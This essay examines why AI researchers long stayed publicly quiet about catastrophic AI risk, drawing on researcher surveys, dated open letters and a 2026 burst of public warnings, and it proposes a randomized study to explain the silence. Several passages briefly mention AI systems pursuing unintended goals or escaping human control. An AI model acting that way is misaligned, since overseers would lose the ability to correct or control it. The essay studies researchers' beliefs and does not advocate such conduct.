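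Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them because he thought many assumed a "doomer" perspective. A self-selected audience can be extremely unrepresentative. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent. AI researchers had answered 5 percent to the question from which this one was adapted.

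AI Impacts has a good reply to the claim that worried people inflated its survey results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

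That last result supports the survey, but it weakens the case for reading 5 percent as a sign of hidden fear. Someone who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines, and who writes 5 percent just to fill in a form, has not been hiding a worry. Taken together, the surveys suggest that much of the field was sincerely unconcerned or had no settled view, while a substantial minority had high private estimates.

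Opinion may have shifted since. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, so the figure is not comparable with the 5 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers who want this could have many worries besides extinction. The report also came out two months after a wave of public warnings, so the result cannot show whether the concern came before or after them.

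### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Pluralistic ignorance requires people to be wrong about what others believe, and one survey measured this directly. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT and before the public warnings of 2023. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, picking one of five ranges such as 20 to 40 percent.

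| Statement | Actual agreement | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
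| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

On the two statements closest to AI risk, the average guess was within two points of the truth. Neither showed an error like the one in the imaginary guessing department, where 70 people were worried and each believed that only 20 were. The survey could detect such errors, because the same people misjudged their colleagues by about 30 points on scaling and on other disciplines. The result counts against pluralistic ignorance as the main reason for silence, at least in this part of AI in 2022. A cascade or sincere lack of concern fits the result better, since both predict that researchers are roughly right about one another.

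The match between guesses and actual opinion is weaker evidence of knowledge for the priority of AGI than for catastrophe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) point out in a longer version of their report that people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle of the scale. If everyone had picked a range at random, the average guess would have been 50 percent, which is only 8 points from the true figure of 58 for AGI but 14 points from the true figure for catastrophe. The average guess for catastrophe was 37 percent, so it probably reflects real knowledge.

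Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Even the best guessers were off by 18.5 points on a typical question. Worried researchers might have guessed too low and unworried ones too high, and only the worried researchers' guesses are relevant to why they kept quiet. The sample may also have known the field's opinions unusually well. It covered about 5 percent of active NLP researchers, and three-quarters of the respondents followed professional debates on Twitter.

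The 36 percent figure raises a different difficulty for pluralistic ignorance, because researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible were a minority, and on average researchers knew it. The figure may overstate concern. In the forum discussion under *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organizers, a reader remarked that "plausible" might mean a 1 percent chance to one person and "not impossible" to another. The figure may also understate concern, since some respondents told the organizers they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something milder than nuclear war.

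Nobody asked these researchers whether they would think less of a colleague who gave a public warning, or whether they expected others to. The survey therefore neither supports nor weakens the norm and reputation accounts. A researcher who correctly believes that a third of her field shares her worry may still have good reason to fear how the other two-thirds would react if she spoke publicly.

Outsiders may have underestimated NLP researchers' concern about AGI, a mistake insiders avoided. Another reader in the forum discussion had expected fewer of these researchers to take AGI seriously or to consider it potentially catastrophic.

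No later survey seems to have repeated the question for AI risk. In the closest one, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panelists will choose "slow," "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that the institute presented the predicted shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Whether or not that objection is right, the question concerns the pace of progress and peers' views in 2030, so it cannot show whether experts misjudge one another's present fears.

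### The public record

Surveys show what researchers think in private. Dated statements show when they spoke.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for research to keep AI robust and beneficial |
| March 22, 2023 | Another letter from the institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
| May 1, 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
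| May 30, 2023 | More than 350 people sign the one-sentence statement on extinction |
| June 4, 2024 | Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies ask for a "right to warn" |
| October 22, 2025 | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely |
| July 2026 | More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down |
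| September 8, 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |

Thousands of people signed the 2015 letter, including many prominent AI researchers, but signing it is poor evidence of speaking in the sense used here. The letter recommended research on reaping AI's benefits while avoiding pitfalls and did not mention extinction, so a researcher with no fear of catastrophe could have signed it.

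The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* required more of its signers. Its organizers wrote in the preface that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they kept the statement short to overcome this obstacle. They also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. Both aims make sense if researchers feared disapproval or thought they were alone. Neither addresses a cascade, since Carol would have no difficulty voicing a concern if she had one. But the preface is only evidence of what the organizers believed. They could have been wrong about why most researchers were quiet, and people with no concern would not have written to correct them.

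Most of the field stayed silent even in 2023, when a small and mostly eminent group spoke out. If the AI Impacts results hold for all 20,000 authors it contacted that year, about 10,000 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or more. The 350 initial signers, some of whom were not researchers, amount to less than 4 percent of that number.

The letter of June 2024 is the clearest sign of fear. Six of its 13 signers withheld their names, including every current OpenAI employee who signed. Neither a cascade nor a lack of concern would explain why people worried enough to sign were unwilling to be identified. Some of their caution may have been due to their contracts rather than their colleagues' opinions.

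By July 2026 the number of signers had risen from 13 to 1,171. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. A junior employee who signs below her own company's chief scientist risks much less than the anonymous signers of 2024 did. The 2026 signers also asked for less than a halt and did not have to say that AI might kill everyone.

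### Bursts and thresholds

In the spring of 2023, two large joint statements and Hinton's departure from Google came within ten weeks. A cascade could produce a sudden rush like this if people chose their own moment to speak, but organizers had collected the signatures on both statements before publishing them, so many people appeared to speak on the same day without having reacted to one another in public. The pause letter also came out before Hinton left, so he did not start the sequence.

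Private opinion did not behave as a cascade predicts either. Researchers who take their colleagues' behavior as evidence should have become more worried when some of the most respected people in the field began to warn of extinction. AI Impacts found the same 5 percent median after those warnings as it had in 2016. The few hundred people who spoke were too small a group to move the median themselves, so their own estimates may have risen sharply. Still, the typical researcher seems to have given their warnings little weight, and someone who is unmoved by Hinton's alarm was probably not relying heavily on a colleague's silence. (A median is a blunt measure, since many people round to 5 percent.)

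The burst of posts in September 2026 is easier to follow because the participants posted publicly and their posts are timestamped. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of the posts. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press but express fear in private. Eighty-three minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. The next day, Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers." Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

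These people described fears they already had. In a cascade, the earlier quiet would have reassured them, and they would have become worried when Coxon spoke. Their accounts fit hidden concern much better, whether they had kept quiet because of a norm, fear for their reputation or a cautious employer. Coxon's remark about executives is the most direct testimony to a gap between private and public views, although it comes from one former employee and concerns company leaders in 2026, not professors in 2015.

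The person who started the burst also doesn't fit a cascade led by the best informed. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike had been one of the leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, but his similar post in 2024 attracted far less attention. If colleagues had been waiting for a well-placed expert to move first, Leike's post should have set off the larger response.

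Thresholds explain the order of events better. A mild joint letter can make it easier to say something stronger alone, and by September more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. Grace's description of concern escalating in small steps also fits these events. But nobody measured how many others had to speak before each researcher would, so a threshold account can be made to fit almost any sequence of waves afterward.

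Some of the people who spoke out in September had spoken publicly about AI risk before. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high." Nanda had signed the 2024 letter under his own name. Hubinger had co-written a 2019 paper on how advanced AI systems might come to pursue unintended goals, which Michael and colleagues cited in 2022 as one possible reason for concern. Both men work on AI safety. Zeteo selected people who agreed with Coxon, so its list cannot show how many colleagues read his post and disagreed, or how many agreed and said nothing.

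### Better systems or other speakers

Every one of these waves came while AI was improving, and a researcher who speaks after seeing a startling new system may be responding only to the technology, not to other people. The two influences are nearly impossible to separate in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter appeared. Hinton attributed his change of mind to the technology. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so.

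The AI Impacts surveys partly show how the new systems affected private opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 percent. Researchers evidently noticed the new systems, but they changed their minds more about when advanced AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. Better systems may therefore have encouraged people to speak by making the subject seem timely and respectable, without making the typical researcher more afraid.

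The timing in September 2026 makes it easier to separate the influence of progress in AI from that of other people's warnings. Hubinger's post quoted Coxon's and followed it by 83 minutes, which left little time for new evidence about AI to appear, so Coxon's post almost certainly prompted it. Coxon might not have had the same effect two years earlier, when Leike posted, because AI systems were far weaker and the public had not yet turned against AI to the same degree. Most likely, progress in AI had made many people ready to speak, and another person's warning determined when they did.

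Some of the September statements do seem to reflect new evidence. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Christiano had discussed such dangers for years, but the short timeline was new, and it reflects a judgment about the systems rather than about his colleagues.

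### A study that could tell the accounts apart

None of this evidence combines private estimates of AI risk, beliefs about peers and a real decision to speak for the same people at the same time. A survey containing a randomized experiment could collect all three.

The organizers would invite authors from the leading AI venues, describing the survey only vaguely and offering payment, as AI Impacts does. Participants would first say in their own words what worries them most about AI, before any question mentions catastrophe. They would then estimate the chance of catastrophe twice, once from their own reading and experience alone and once taking their colleagues' apparent views into account. Next they would guess their colleagues' median estimate, the share of colleagues who have thought seriously about the question, and the share who would think less of someone for giving a public warning.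 A small bonus for accurate guesses would discourage careless ones. Finally, participants would say whether they themselves would think less of someone who gave such a warning.

A computer would then assign her at random to read one of four pages:

- unrelated facts about AI conferences, for comparison
- a recent and little-known test result that makes AI look somewhat more dangerous
- her colleagues' anonymous estimates of the risk
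- her colleagues' anonymous views of people who give public warnings

The last two pages require real figures, which could come from a smaller first round. After reading, each participant would estimate the risk again and say anonymously whether she agrees that severe AI risk is a serious concern. She would then receive a real invitation to sign a public statement of that view. The organizers would publish the names only after the study closed, so no participant could react to another's signature.

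| Account | Two estimates at the start | Page that raises the number of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Higher from her own evidence alone | The test result |
| Pluralistic ignorance | About the same | Colleagues' estimates |
| Norm resting on a mistaken fear of disapproval | About the same | Colleagues' views of people who warn |
| Real disapproval or reputational herding | May be about the same | None, though many agree anonymously |
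| Sincere lack of concern | About the same, and low | The test result, if it persuades her |

The first column distinguishes a cascade from sincere lack of concern, which the surveys so far cannot do. It works only if people can report what they would think without their colleagues' influence, and some will find that hard. Participants' answers in their own words provide a second check. For example, a researcher who names misinformation as her main worry, gives a low estimate both times and declines to sign is probably just unconcerned.

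Another experiment could separate real disapproval from reputational herding. The organizers could ask researchers who make hiring decisions to rate the same fictional job candidate, telling only half of them that she has publicly warned about extinction. If those told about the warning consider her less competent, a candidate who keeps quiet is protecting her reputation for ability. If they think she is equally competent but would rather not work with her, that suggests a norm against such warnings. The organizers could also tell half of all the raters that colleagues will see their ratings. Harsher ratings from this half would suggest that people punish warnings partly for show, as students did in the wine experiment by Willer and colleagues.

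The main experiment is affordable. Suppose 10 percent of the comparison group would sign and one of the other pages raises this to 15 percent. The study would need about 690 people per page, or roughly 2,750 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. AI Impacts recruited 2,778 in 2023. Paying each participant $50, the figure AI Impacts mentions for its own payments, would cost less than $140,000.

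Such a study would explain why some researchers are still silent after years of hearing warnings, the causes of which may have changed since 2015. It could also record the next burst as it happens. The September 2026 burst took hours, so only a survey already in progress could have recorded what people privately believed the day before. If the organizers spread the initial questions over a year, with about 230 new participants each month, they would have a recent measurement of private concern whenever another resignation like Coxon's occurred. Within weeks, they could see whether the people who then spoke up had changed their minds or had only become more willing to say what they already believed.
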